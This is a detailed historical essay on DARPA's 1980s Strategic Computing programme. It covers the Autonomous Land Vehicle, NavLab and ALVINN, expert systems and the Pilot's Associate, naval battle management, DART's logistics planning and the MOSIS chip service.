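The program also had trouble working out the shape of the road. A single picture does not show how far away a point is, so the program assumed that the road was flat. When the vehicle rocked on its undercarriage, the camera tilted, and the two sides of a straight road seemed to converge or spread apart. A second method allowed for hills by assuming that the road had a constant width, but it made errors on curves. Maryland devised a third that handled both hills and curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. The engineers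 had hoped for one general method but were collecting a separate one for each kind of road.

Speed made all this harder. The steering needed a correction every 40 milliseconds, and the best vision programs were about a thousand times too slow for that. The vehicle therefore drove along a path calculated from one picture while the computer worked on the next. Lowrie and colleagues estimated that after D metres on such a path the vehicle could be 0.3 + 0.02D metres off course. They allowed half a metre, which gives D = 10. Each path had to last for two rounds of processing, so

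2 × speed × processing time ≤ 10 metres.

If the vehicle took one picture every 5 metres, the computer had 3.6 seconds to process each picture at 5 km/h, but only 0.9 seconds at 20 km/h. In 1987 Turk and colleagues still needed just over two seconds per picture. At top speed the vehicle might travel 18 metres between pictures. The speed target therefore favoured quick, simple vision methods over careful ones, regardless of which had better long-term prospects.

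### The demonstrations

Lowrie and colleagues set out the planned series in 1985. Their figures can be compared with what the vehicle did.

| Date | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by vision | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 86% by vision |
| November 1985 | 5 km of road with sharp corners at 10 km/h, all by vision | Passed a course with a sharp bend, a junction and a turn-round |
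| 1986 | 20 km of road at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: avoided obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | Summer: first cross-country drives, at up to 5 km/h |

The first demonstration was easy. Martin had surveyed the track to within 15 centimetres, and the vehicle could follow this stored map whenever the vision program lost the road. It used vision for 870 metres, comfortably more than the rules required, but its average speed was only about 3.5 km/h. DARPA announced that no autonomous vehicle had ever driven even a hundredth as fast, but a Japanese car had already followed white lines at 30 km/h.

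In November the vehicle had to drive without the map as a fallback. Martin added a laser scanner, which measured distances and could detect obstacles and the road surface. The vehicle passed but behaved erratically. Roland and Shiman attribute this to the complexity of the system, which by then had at least 25,000 lines of code running on ten processors.

Accounts of the vehicle's performance in 1986 differ. Gilliam, in a study for the Good Science Project, writes that the vehicle drove at 20 km/h on a 10-kilometre track with junctions and some obstacles. Turk and colleagues, who built the vision system, report that the longest public run was 4.5 kilometres and that the vehicle reached 20 km/h only where there was nothing to avoid. They are more likely to be right, since they were there and had no reason to play down their own results. Gilliam also writes that the vehicle met its agreed benchmarks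 in the early demonstrations. It may have met the terms DARPA accepted on the day, but it fell well short of the 20 kilometres planned for 1986.

The vehicle's best result came in the summer of 1987, outside the formal demonstrations. A team from Hughes, one of the research contractors, brought its own planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. The vehicle chose a route from a digital map and drove it across open country, steering around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reports that similar trials continued for about a year over distances of several kilometres, and that the vehicle completed about three-quarters of them. This was roughly what DARPA had wanted for 1987, and it came from letting researchers test their work on the vehicle.

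The formal demonstration that November took place on a road. The vehicle averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10 km/h, and reached a top speed of 20 km/h. It drove around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

### Why DARPA cancelled it

On 6 November 1987, the day after that success, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to decide what to do next. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that the tests had nothing to do with the actual state of the research, and that Martin was spending much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for the next show when it should have been combining the new ones DARPA was paying for.

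Kanade had a stake in the matter, since his university ran a rival vehicle and stood to gain if the money moved. But Martin's own engineers had seen the danger two years earlier. Lowrie and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the first two demonstrations needed no major breakthroughs, while those of 1986 and 1987 faced "significant technology voids", above all in vision. They warned that the programme would become short-sighted unless research went into the general, long-range problems.

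DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few came. Many preferred to collect pictures from its sensors and take them to their own laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus about $2 million for related projects. The Army had no requirement for a robotic vehicle and had put little into this one. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

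### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Early milestones can be poor evidence about later ones, because engineers may reach them with methods that cannot meet the later ones. The vehicle needed only a stored map, a flat road and a colour rule tuned to one stretch of Colorado tarmac to meet its 1985 milestone. Driving through unfamiliar country required a program that could recognise its surroundings, and refining the earlier methods would not have produced one. The vehicle's increase in speed from 5 to 10 to 20 km/h mostly measured Martin's progress on familiar roads, though it looked like steady progress towards the goal.

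The tests also took time that Martin could have spent looking for something better. It began preparing for the June 1986 demonstration in December 1985. In the last two months it ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track, and the vehicle's engine wore out before the end of the year. The engineers had concluded from the first demonstration that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept". In the short term they were right, since a failure in front of the press could have damaged the whole of Strategic Computing. But one contractor's obstacle-avoidance program, written under this pressure, was so specialised that it worked only on roads, and the company could not test it in a car park.

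Outside researchers found it hard to run their programs on the vehicle. Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and until at least late 1987 the company had no connection to the ARPANET, over which researchers might have sent their programs. Adapting a program to the vehicle took weeks of help from Martin's staff, who could seldom spare the time.

The vehicle's milestones set speed and distance but barely specified how varied the roads or the light should be. The speech programme's specification had a similar weakness, because it left the difficulty of the grammar open. In both cases the contractor did what the test measured. Harpy's search method proved useful on harder speech tasks, but little of Martin's early road-following software had a use beyond the vehicle.

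Martin's work improved during 1986 and 1987. It added a path planner, an obstacle detector and a library of image-processing programs from Carnegie Mellon, and installed Warp, a parallel computer developed there with Strategic Computing money. By then the software was modular enough for engineers to swap parts. If the programme had run for another two or three years, some of Kanade's complaint might no longer have applied, but the programme would still have lacked a general method of vision because nobody had developed one.

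### NavLab

Ohlander had expected the demonstrations to crowd out research. In 1984 he gave Carnegie Mellon a contract for road-following on a small test vehicle, partly because, he told Roland and Shiman, he had "a hankering to just see what a university could do" with much less money. The university already had a six-wheeled robot, the Terregator, that it drove around a park near the campus. It had the same sort of trouble as Martin's vehicle. With its black-and-white cameras, it lost the edge of the grey path and sometimes mistook a tree trunk for a road, and the researchers resorted to marking the path with masking tape.

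The robot could not carry enough sensors, and its radio link was too slow to send their data to the computers indoors. In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to convert two vans for less than $1.2 million. Budget cuts reduced the order to one, a Chevrolet that became the first NavLab and was running tests by early 1986. Charles Thorpe, who led the work, liked to say that it had on-board power, computers, sensors and graduate students. The students could find and fix faults on the spot.

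NavLab had no yearly speed test to pass. In its early runs it moved at 10 centimetres a second, about a thirtieth of the speed Martin's vehicle was then reaching. Gilliam argues that without a yearly test, the group could choose methods for their accuracy and rely on faster computers to increase the speed later. The group also borrowed the blackboard from the speech programme's Hearsay-II, using a version of it to share information between the parts of NavLab's software.

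NavLab had no demonstrations to give, but it did not solve the central problem either. In 1991 the group still reported that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road. Its job was also meant to include combining other contractors' components, but it had given up on this because programs written for laboratory conditions did not work well on the van. It did have time to try methods that might fail, and one of them succeeded.

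Like Martin's vehicle, NavLab was a DARPA project. It had a practical goal, and a programme manager had moved money to it after seeing a weakness elsewhere. Comparing the two vehicles therefore contrasts frequent public tests with patient experiment within one mission-oriented programme, and provides little evidence of how a university would have fared without a mission. The comparison is also uneven, because Carnegie Mellon had years of experience with robots and vision, while Martin had to learn about vision as it went.

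### ALVINN and the drive across America

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in the group, described a different approach in 1988. His program, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), learned to steer from examples and had no rule about what a road looks like.

A neural network is made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a number based on the total to the next layer. ALVINN had three layers. The first received the picture and the last gave the steering direction. To train the network, Pomerleau used about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads for which he knew the right answer. After an example, the training program measured the error E between the network's answer and the right one, and changed each weight w by

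Δw = −η × ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, so each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation starts at the last layer and works back to the first, which is why it is called backpropagation.

This removed the need to decide in advance that tarmac is blue or that roads are flat. If a pattern of light and dark went with a left turn in the training pictures, the network could use it even if no engineer had noticed it. The network could learn to ignore shadows if the pictures included them, but it could still go wrong on a road unlike any it had been trained on. Gilliam judges that in 1988 ALVINN drove about as well as the group's hand-written programs, so its advantage was that it was easy to improve. Thorpe recalled that by 1990 Pomerleau was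 ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

DARPA's plan for the vehicle did not include neural networks, which Roland and Shiman say Strategic Computing "discounted". Hidden Markov models had a similar history in the speech programme.

In July 1995 Pomerleau and another researcher, Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a converted Pontiac minivan, the fifth NavLab. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2015) gives the route as Pittsburgh to San Diego, though some accounts, including Gilliam's, start it in Washington. The institute says that the van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98 per cent. The two men worked the throttle and the brake, according to the institute's page on *Navlab 5*. The steering could not handle some conditions, such as new tarmac in Kansas at night, without painted lines.

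Pomerleau had replaced ALVINN that spring with a program called RALPH, which steered on the famous drive by locating the road ahead in video images and working out which way to turn. The Robot Report says that he scrapped ALVINN and started afresh, while Gilliam describes RALPH as a combination of ALVINN's network and a road model more like Martin's. On either account, the drive is weaker evidence for neural networks than people often take it to be. The car-parts maker Delco, a company called AssistWare and the university sponsored the trip.

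### How much led to today's driverless cars

In 1995, Pomerleau and Jochem said that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. DARPA later tested how close it was with a series of prize races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert unaided, but none got further than nine miles. Several vehicles finished a second desert race in October 2005, which Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. In 2007, Carnegie Mellon won a third race, held among traffic on mock city streets.

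Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, then started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. As of late 2026, Waymo runs a ride service on city streets with nobody in the driver's seat.

Brachman and his co-authors, who worked on AI at DARPA, trace this industry back through the races to the vehicle of the 1980s. The people and institutions involved support part of that account. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon supplied the Terregator and converted the first NavLab, led the university's teams in the races. One of his students, Chris Urmson, helped lead the team that won in 2007 and joined Google's project early. Thrun had taught at Carnegie Mellon before moving to Stanford. The university also kept working on automated driving between the two DARPA efforts. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes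 automated cars and city buses that changed lanes and avoided obstacles.

Martin Marietta had much less lasting influence and did not become a major developer of driverless cars. Keith Gremban, one of the engineers who described the first demonstration, had moved to Carnegie Mellon by 1987.

Some broad ideas carried over. Like Martin's vehicle, Stanley combined a camera with laser scanners, and its software passed information from perception to planning to steering. But almost any designer would have arrived at this arrangement, and the methods were mostly new. Stanley located itself by satellite, which Martin's vehicle could not do. It also followed a corridor that DARPA had laid down, whereas Martin's vehicle had planned its own route across country. Thrun credits the victory to machine learning, which the team used before and during the race. That approach is closer to ALVINN than to "Red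 minus Blue", though by 2005 machine learning was a large field with many other sources.

Thrun, who owed much of his career to DARPA's races, writes that self-driving cars would not exist without the agency. He means the races and the officials who ran them, and does not mention the Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns built self-driving vehicles with money from the carmaker Daimler, which later lost interest. Dave Roos writes in a popular history that many regard Dickmanns as the father of the modern self-driving car.

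The strongest case for Strategic Computing is that it enlarged and sustained the group at Carnegie Mellon. When the programme began, DARPA's annual budget for machine vision rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million, in large part because of the planned vehicle. But the university had robots on the road before it had NavLab, and other sponsors paid for some of the later work. The programme may have brought driverless cars forward by keeping the group together through the late 1980s, but nobody has shown by how much. The demonstrations near Denver probably contributed little to that progress.

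## General-purpose expert systems and the Pilot's Associate

DARPA had better grounds for confidence in expert systems than in machine vision, because companies were already saving money with expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure its computers for each customer's order, and by the mid-1980s the company estimated the savings at $40 million a year. All three of Strategic Computing's military applications needed expert systems, and DARPA hoped to build software that could serve all three.

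### Facts, rules and chaining

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts about the case in hand and if-then rules taken from human specialists, and an inference engine, the program that applies the rules to the facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aircraft has 900 kg of fuel in its left tank and 1,500 kg in its right tank, and needs 2,000 kg to finish its mission. The left tank's valve has received the command to open, but the fuel level there is not falling. The knowledge base contains three rules:

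1. If a tank's valve has received the command to open and the tank's level is not falling, then the valve is stuck.
2. If a tank's valve is stuck, then the fuel in that tank is unusable.
3. If the usable fuel is less than the mission needs, then the mission plan must change.

At first only rule 1 applies. The engine "fires" it, which adds the fact that the left valve is stuck. Rule 2 now applies and cuts the usable fuel from 2,400 kg to 1,500 kg. The mission needs 2,000 kg, so rule 3 fires as well. This is called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as a change of plan, and searches for rules and facts that would support it.

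Nobody has to specify the order in which the rules fire. A specialist can add a rule about fuel leaks without rewriting the program, and the inference engine can list the rules it used so that a pilot or mechanic can check them.

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built what many regard as the first expert system, DENDRAL, which identified molecules from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum concluded that an expert system's success depended most on how much good knowledge it held. The Stanford researchers later turned a medical system, MYCIN, into a "shell" called EMYCIN, an inference engine that people could load with rules from another field.

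### The search for a general-purpose system

MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years to produce, and in the early 1980s companies were still building expert systems for one client at a time. DARPA wanted a much more capable, ready-made shell that was "substantially independent of particular applications" and that programmers could fill with knowledge about vehicles, aircraft or fleets. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system". Saul Amarel, who directed DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, thought the phrase was a contradiction in terms. Roland and Shiman reply that people can learn a general way of reasoning and apply it to different subjects, so a program might do the same.

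In February 1984 Ronald Ohlander, the manager for AI, asked for proposals and received fifty. He chose Teknowledge, a Californian start-up, to build the general tool. Lynn Conway, who was running Strategic Computing, insisted on a second contractor, so he added IntelliCorp, another start-up a few miles away. Other contractors worked on narrower problems, such as how a system could explain its conclusions.

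IntelliCorp received $1.29 million to extend its shell, KEE. The new version had to help people enter knowledge, compare several hypothetical situations, make plans, and revise its conclusions when the facts changed. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in one program. Teknowledge received $1.8 million over two years for ABE, software that would let separately written components work together. In October 1986 DARPA's manager asked for another $5.4 million to continue it.

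Hiring two companies gave DARPA only limited protection, because Feigenbaum had helped to found both and both depended on the assumption that a general tool could soon be built.

Neither delivered the tool. ABE arrived late and lacked some of the promised abilities. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that developers would still have to use their own intelligence to fit components together. Contractors did use ABE to model the Pilot's Associate and to prototype a naval planning system. But ABE was written in LISP, and General Motors, one of Teknowledge's investors, wanted its expert systems in C, which was more widely used. The second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend DARPA's money on a translation.

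IntelliCorp added several of the planned features to KEE. After Richard Fikes, its head of research, left in October 1987, the remaining researchers each concentrated on their own part of the problem, and the parts did not fit together. Jack Schwartz's decision to cut AI funding then left both companies with no prospect of further support for their tools. They went back mainly to building custom systems.

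### Why faster computers did not close the gap

The 1983 plan called for expert systems with 30,000 rules, firing 12,000 rules a second. That was 15 times the 2,000 rules of an average system and 120 to 240 times the speed. By 1987, an article by Hayes-Roth described the goal as 10,000 rules or more and at least a hundredfold gain in speed. His revision of the article for a 1992 edition gave no forecast of speed. According to Roland and Shiman, the military applications never had a system of the promised size and speed.

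Faster computers could help with the second number, but much of the difficulty lay in the rules. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule to the fuel example: "If a fuel gauge's reading does not change for five minutes, then the gauge is faulty." The rule is sensible, but the same steady reading can now lead the program to conclude both that the valve is stuck and that the gauge is broken. Whoever adds the rule has to notice the conflict and decide which explanation the program should prefer. A set of 2,000 rules contains about 2 million pairs, and a set of 30,000 contains about 450 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to find the ones that conflict. Hayes-Roth wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that a rule-based system could grow and remain intelligible.

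Collecting the rules was slow too. At MYCIN's rate of about 24 rules per person-year, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Better tools sped up small projects. At an October 1985 workshop recorded in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986), Robert Brown of NASA described a system his group had built in about three months to monitor the tracking of the space shuttle. The specialists had guessed that they used a thousand rules or more, but the program needed only 110. In tests, a panel of eight experts judged all its decisions correct, and it usually made them earlier than the experts did.

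If two people did that work in three months, they produced 220 rules per person-year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 136 person-years, which is a large but not absurd project. But the rate would probably have fallen as the rule set grew, because each new rule could conflict with more existing ones. The shuttle task was also unusually well defined. Brown warned that expert systems start to give "very, very idiotic answers" at the edge of their knowledge, and combat is likely to take a system to that edge often.

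Uncertain evidence caused a further problem. Suppose a radar is as likely as not to be guiding a missile, and either of two warning signals, taken alone, would raise the probability to 70 per cent. If the signals are independent, together they make the odds 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84 per cent. If both come from the same fault in the same receiver, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 70 per cent. So the program needs both a reliable figure for each rule and information about how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, and the number of possible dependencies grows as rules are added. DARPA paid General Electric and the University of Massachusetts to work on reasoning under uncertainty, but the Air Force's managers of the Pilot's Associate still listed it as a gap in 1991.

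DARPA expected parallel computers to supply the speed. John Retelle, its manager for the Pilot's Associate, told the 1985 workshop that he hoped parallelism would make computers about 10,000 times faster. Processors can share some of an expert system's work, because each can compare different rules with the facts. Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and M. A. Whelan, in a paper in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), cite studies in which this matching accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the operations. But the steps in a chain of reasoning have to run in order, so in the fuel example rule 3 cannot fire until rule 2 has.

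If a fraction p of the work divides perfectly among N processors and the rest does not divide at all, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however many processors there are. With p at 90 per cent the limit is tenfold, and with p at 70 per cent it is little more than threefold. The calculation is rough because it assumes all operations take equal time. A cleverer program might also divide more of the work, and faster individual processors would help. But parallel matching alone could not have come near the 120-fold gain that the plan required.

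### Five expert systems in one cockpit

The Pilot's Associate needed several expert systems to work together fast enough to be useful in a dogfight. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, one assessed the aircraft's condition, one planned the mission, one planned tactics, and one managed communication with the pilot.

In February 1986 two teams won contracts for the Pilot's Associate. Lockheed led eight companies and universities on a version for air-to-air combat, for $13.2 million. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three on a version for attacking ground targets, for $8.8 million. Each company agreed to pay half the cost, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter.

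Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, six times too slow for a real aircraft. According to the Good Science Project's study, nobody regarded this as behind schedule, because much of the software was not running on the fastest machines available. Retelle's 1985 timetable partly supports this. It did not require the second demonstration to run in real time, but it scheduled that demonstration for fiscal 1987, which had ended about half a year before March 1988.

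McDonnell's system did much worse. Lizza and his co-authors report that at its second demonstration, which they date to June 1988, the system took about two hours to compute one minute of flight, and only one of six planned parts of the mission worked. The team had designed the software for a future computer with a very large number of processors. To give each processor something to do, it had broken the reasoning into very small rules, each with a single action. But the team had only six LISP workstations and a small general-purpose machine. The small rules led to duplication, needed extra markers to fire in the right order, and forced the machines to stop and exchange updates after every step.

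The team then rebuilt the system in five months with larger rules and more conventional code. In February 1989 it ran in real time, partly because it did less. It relied on a map of dangerous areas that the computers had taken several minutes to prepare beforehand, and its aircraft monitoring covered little besides fuel. Lizza and his co-authors warn that one can credibly claim only that the system had become impressively faster. Even so, the gain came from replacing a design meant for the technology DARPA hoped to have with methods that suited the computers in the laboratory.

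Making the expert systems agree was another difficulty, which Retelle had foreseen. In 1985 he imagined a pilot with an engine on fire, unknown radars tracking him, an order to fly somewhere else and two missiles approaching, and asked, "Who gets to the pilot first?" Each component of Lockheed's system pursued its own objective, and the components sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, one might recommend turning to attack while another recommended saving fuel.

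Lockheed's answer was a "plan and goal graph", which linked the pilot's actions to the plans they might belong to, and those plans to their goals. If the actions looked like an escape, the program could favour advice on escaping. This made the advice more coherent, but only if the program interpreted those actions correctly. It still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where the aircraft would be after them.

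The project changed course soon after Lockheed's successful demonstration. The Good Science Project's account says the Air Force chose this because it was pleased with the results. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something for an existing aircraft, which shocked Lizza and his colleagues. Their version is more convincing, since it draws on Lizza's recollections, and his 1991 paper also refers to a "redirection" towards current or planned aircraft.

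Retelle had expected to show a full mission in real time by the end of fiscal 1990. The final demonstration took place in June 1992, more than a year and a half later. Officially it was an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the project had failed, and said that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade. The Army later applied the idea to helicopters in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes it as the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time.

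### A stated aim or a later excuse

In 1991, before that final demonstration, Banks and Lizza defended the project's need for nonexistent technology on the grounds that it fitted the goal of pulling the technology base forward. Retelle, like Cooper, was already thinking along these lines in October 1985, before either team had a contract. He called coordinating several expert systems "a research and development challenge". Asked why the project needed separate systems, he answered in part that DARPA wanted some tasks to be harder than others. Monitoring the aircraft looked fairly easy, while planning tactics required very fast prediction. *The Pilot's Associate*, an engineering paper, also lists among the project's objectives an "application environment" for Strategic Computing's basic technologies.

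But Retelle mostly described the project as a user of technology that other researchers would finish. In its second phase, the contractors would move their software to a parallel computer of their choice from elsewhere in Strategic Computing, and add new work on speech and expert systems as it became available. He gave a date for a complete real-time simulation, and said that the basic objective was to help the pilot "be the best fighter pilot he possibly can be". A listener in 1985 would have expected a working aid as well as a list of research problems. Banks and Lizza's defence fairly describes one of the project's aims, but it does not excuse the failure to achieve the other.

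The project may also have had little pull on component research. The Good Science Project's study points out that the Pilot's Associate managers had no direct power over the DARPA officials who funded that research. The managers could report that they needed a better way to reason under uncertainty, but could not make anyone fund one. After the change of course in 1988, they had less reason to look for such gaps because they now had to fit a system into an existing aircraft. Lizza and his co-authors acknowledged the change in 1991, describing the project as "requirements driven rather than technology driven".

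## Parts of Strategic Computing that were delivered

The Navy's application, Battle Management, used the same kind of expert systems as the Pilot's Associate, and by 1987 one of them was helping to monitor the Pacific Fleet. A shared chip-making service and several new parallel computers also worked. Defenders of Strategic Computing also credit it with DART, a planning tool that the armed forces used in the Gulf War. The 1983 plan deserves only part of the credit for these successes, because DARPA had started some of the work earlier and DART was not in the plan.

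### Naval Battle Management

DARPA soon split Battle Management into three programmes, one each for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, a carrier group at sea, and the Army. According to the Good Science Project, the contractors installed computers near the headquarters in 1985 and had the test bed ready by March 1986, with live data but isolated so that a faulty prototype could not disturb real operations.

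In June 1986 the contractors installed the first of five planned expert systems, which was soon used to keep track of ships. By 1987 some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes with the headquarters system. That tenfold gain is a best case, and the study does not report the typical gain or whether the plans were as good. But the Navy decided to keep the system, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a laboratory test.

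The fleet's planners also had an easier problem than the Pilot's Associate team because they had more time. They used to wait 15 hours for an answer, so getting one in 90 minutes was a great help, though it would be far too slow for a pilot in a dogfight. DARPA had estimated that Battle Management would need about ten billion operations a second, far more than any computer could perform in 1986, but the first expert system was useful without that speed.

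The carrier system continued work that Allen Newell and others at Carnegie Mellon had begun in the 1970s. The Navy put it on a ship early in 1986 and took it on a six-month tour later that year, although it could not yet run in real time. Most of the university's researchers had no security clearance, so they developed the software with made-up data. Twice a year they gave the Navy a new version and waited to hear how it had performed on real data.

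The 1983 plan included Battle Management but gave no year for the Navy to start using it. Strategic Computing was probably the main reason the Pearl Harbor system was built, though the Navy shared the cost. It deserves less credit for the carrier system, which built on a decade of earlier work.

Accounts differ on whether the officers could talk to the system. The contractor BBN supplied its language interface, IRUS, which had a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words in 1986, including naval jargon. The Good Science Project's study describes IRUS in one place as a program for understanding and generating language, and in another as a speech recogniser with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

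IRUS almost certainly took typed questions. Even Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx could recognise only about 1,000 spoken words in 1989. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (Bates, Ellard and colleagues, 1991) describes an early attempt at BBN to add speech to DART. It estimates that spoken questions to DART's database would need about 5,000 words "even for just a good demonstration", and treats most of that work as still to come. BBN would hardly have written this if it had had such a system running at Pearl Harbor five years earlier. With typed input, a 5,000-word vocabulary mainly requires writing a large dictionary and grammar.

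### DART and the Gulf War

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, helped planners at the US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM) work out how to move troops and cargo overseas. It was built around a database of movements that listed each unit's place of origin, ports of departure and arrival, final destination, and deadline for reaching each stage. The version BBN used for development held about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records.

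In a crisis, a planner usually started from an old plan and changed it. DART showed each movement as a row of coloured bars, one for each stage of the journey. The planner could edit the movements, the ports, and the ships and aircraft available, then run a simulation to see whether everything would arrive on time.

Suppose a force has 12,000 tons of equipment and needs all of it by day 30. Two ships can carry 4,000 tons each, and the voyage takes 15 days each way. If loading takes no time, the first 8,000 tons arrive on day 15, but a ship has to go back for the rest, which arrives on day 45. The planner adds a third ship, runs the simulation again, and finds that everything arrives on day 15. A real plan had thousands of such movements competing for the same ports and ships, so working through each change by hand was slow.

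Bates and colleagues report that DART's computers at USTRANSCOM had cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Their source was a personal communication, and they do not say how many analyses the figure covers. The figure is still believable, since the gain is only threefold and applies to a specific task.

The team built DART quickly, though the exact time is hard to establish. The contract number dates the award to fiscal 1990, which began in October 1989, and a draft users' manual was ready by 9 November 1990, at most about 13 months into the contract and three months after US forces began moving to Saudi Arabia. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, attribute the approach to "rapid prototype development", in which users' requirements and the software develop together. The Navy's test bed had been developed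 in much the same way.

It is less clear how much of DART was artificial intelligence. Bates and colleagues present the project as a demonstration of AI planning and scheduling, but the components they list are mostly a database, editors and a simulator. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, say that AI research "made major contributions" to DART. They were arguing for more such research, and they do not say in their introduction which parts of DART depended on it.

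DART could not have met a date in the 1983 plan, because USTRANSCOM did not exist until 1987. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, places DART in a separate research programme run by DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, which had $66 million for 1989 to 1998. Roland and Shiman count it as a product of Strategic Computing. Both may be partly right, since the same DARPA office was responsible for Strategic Computing and DART, but Strategic Computing was at most one of several causes of DART.

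### Did DART repay 30 years of AI research?

Victor Reis, who directed DARPA from April 1990 to June 1991, is the usual source for the claim that DART repaid the agency's entire investment in AI. The claim has appeared in several forms.

| Where it appears | What DART is said to have repaid | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, 1994 | All DARPA's AI research over 30 years | The word "reportedly" |
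| Tate, 1996 | All US government AI research over 30 years | The Commerce Department's report |
| Hedberg, 2002 | All DARPA's AI investment over 30 years, within a few months | Reis |
| Roland and Shiman, 2002 | All of Strategic Computing | Hedberg's article |

The claim was in print by August 1994, in the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which did not mention Reis. Two years later Tate left out "reportedly" and extended the claim from DARPA to the whole government. Hedberg's article *DART: Revolutionizing Logistics Planning* attributes the claim to Reis. In *ARPA and SCI*, Branwen quotes Hedberg's version and points out that Roland and Shiman cite Hedberg's article for a much smaller claim.

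None of these versions includes a calculation, and the savings would have had to be very large. According to the Commerce Department's assessment, the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research in the early 1990s. It spent less in earlier decades, so a billion dollars is a reasonable round figure for testing the claim. If a planner's day cost $500, saving two days on an analysis would save $1,000, and it would take a million analyses to save a billion dollars. Planners' time alone therefore cannot account for the claim.

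The savings would have to come mainly from transport. By its own count, USTRANSCOM moved nearly 504,000 passengers and 3.7 million tons of dry cargo to the Gulf in about seven months. Savings of a billion dollars would equal about $270 per ton of that cargo, or more per ton not counting cargo that moved before DART was ready. In the Commerce Department's account, DART scheduled only the movement from Europe.

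Better planning might have saved that much, for instance by sending some cargo by sea instead of by air. Showing that it did would require comparing what the forces shipped with what they would have shipped without DART, and none of these accounts does so. Branwen adds that even if the claim is true, it may only show how expensive wars are, how badly the military had planned its logistics, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

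### MOSIS

The chip-making service, MOSIS, has much better records. DARPA formally set it up in January 1981, nearly three years before the Strategic Computing plan. Robert Kahn approved the service, and the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California ran it.

Manufacturers make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A production run of 10 to 20 wafers cost $50,000 to $60,000, far too much for a student who wanted to test one design. MOSIS collected designs over DARPA's computer network, put many of them on the same wafer, and sent them to a commercial factory. If 100 designs share a $55,000 run, each costs $550. In 1988 a researcher could buy a chip 7 millimetres square for $258.

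Sharing a wafer was practical only if everyone drew their designs to the same rules. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Lynn Conway, who later rewrote the Strategic Computing plan, had devised a set based on a single unit of length, λ. Neighbouring metal strips, for example, had to be at least 3λ apart. If λ was one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), the minimum gap was 3 microns. When factories learned to make smaller parts, the designer could shrink the whole design by reducing λ, without redrawing it.

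MOSIS also allowed for faulty chips by making several copies of each design. If each copy had a 40 per cent chance of failing, MOSIS made three, so the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent.

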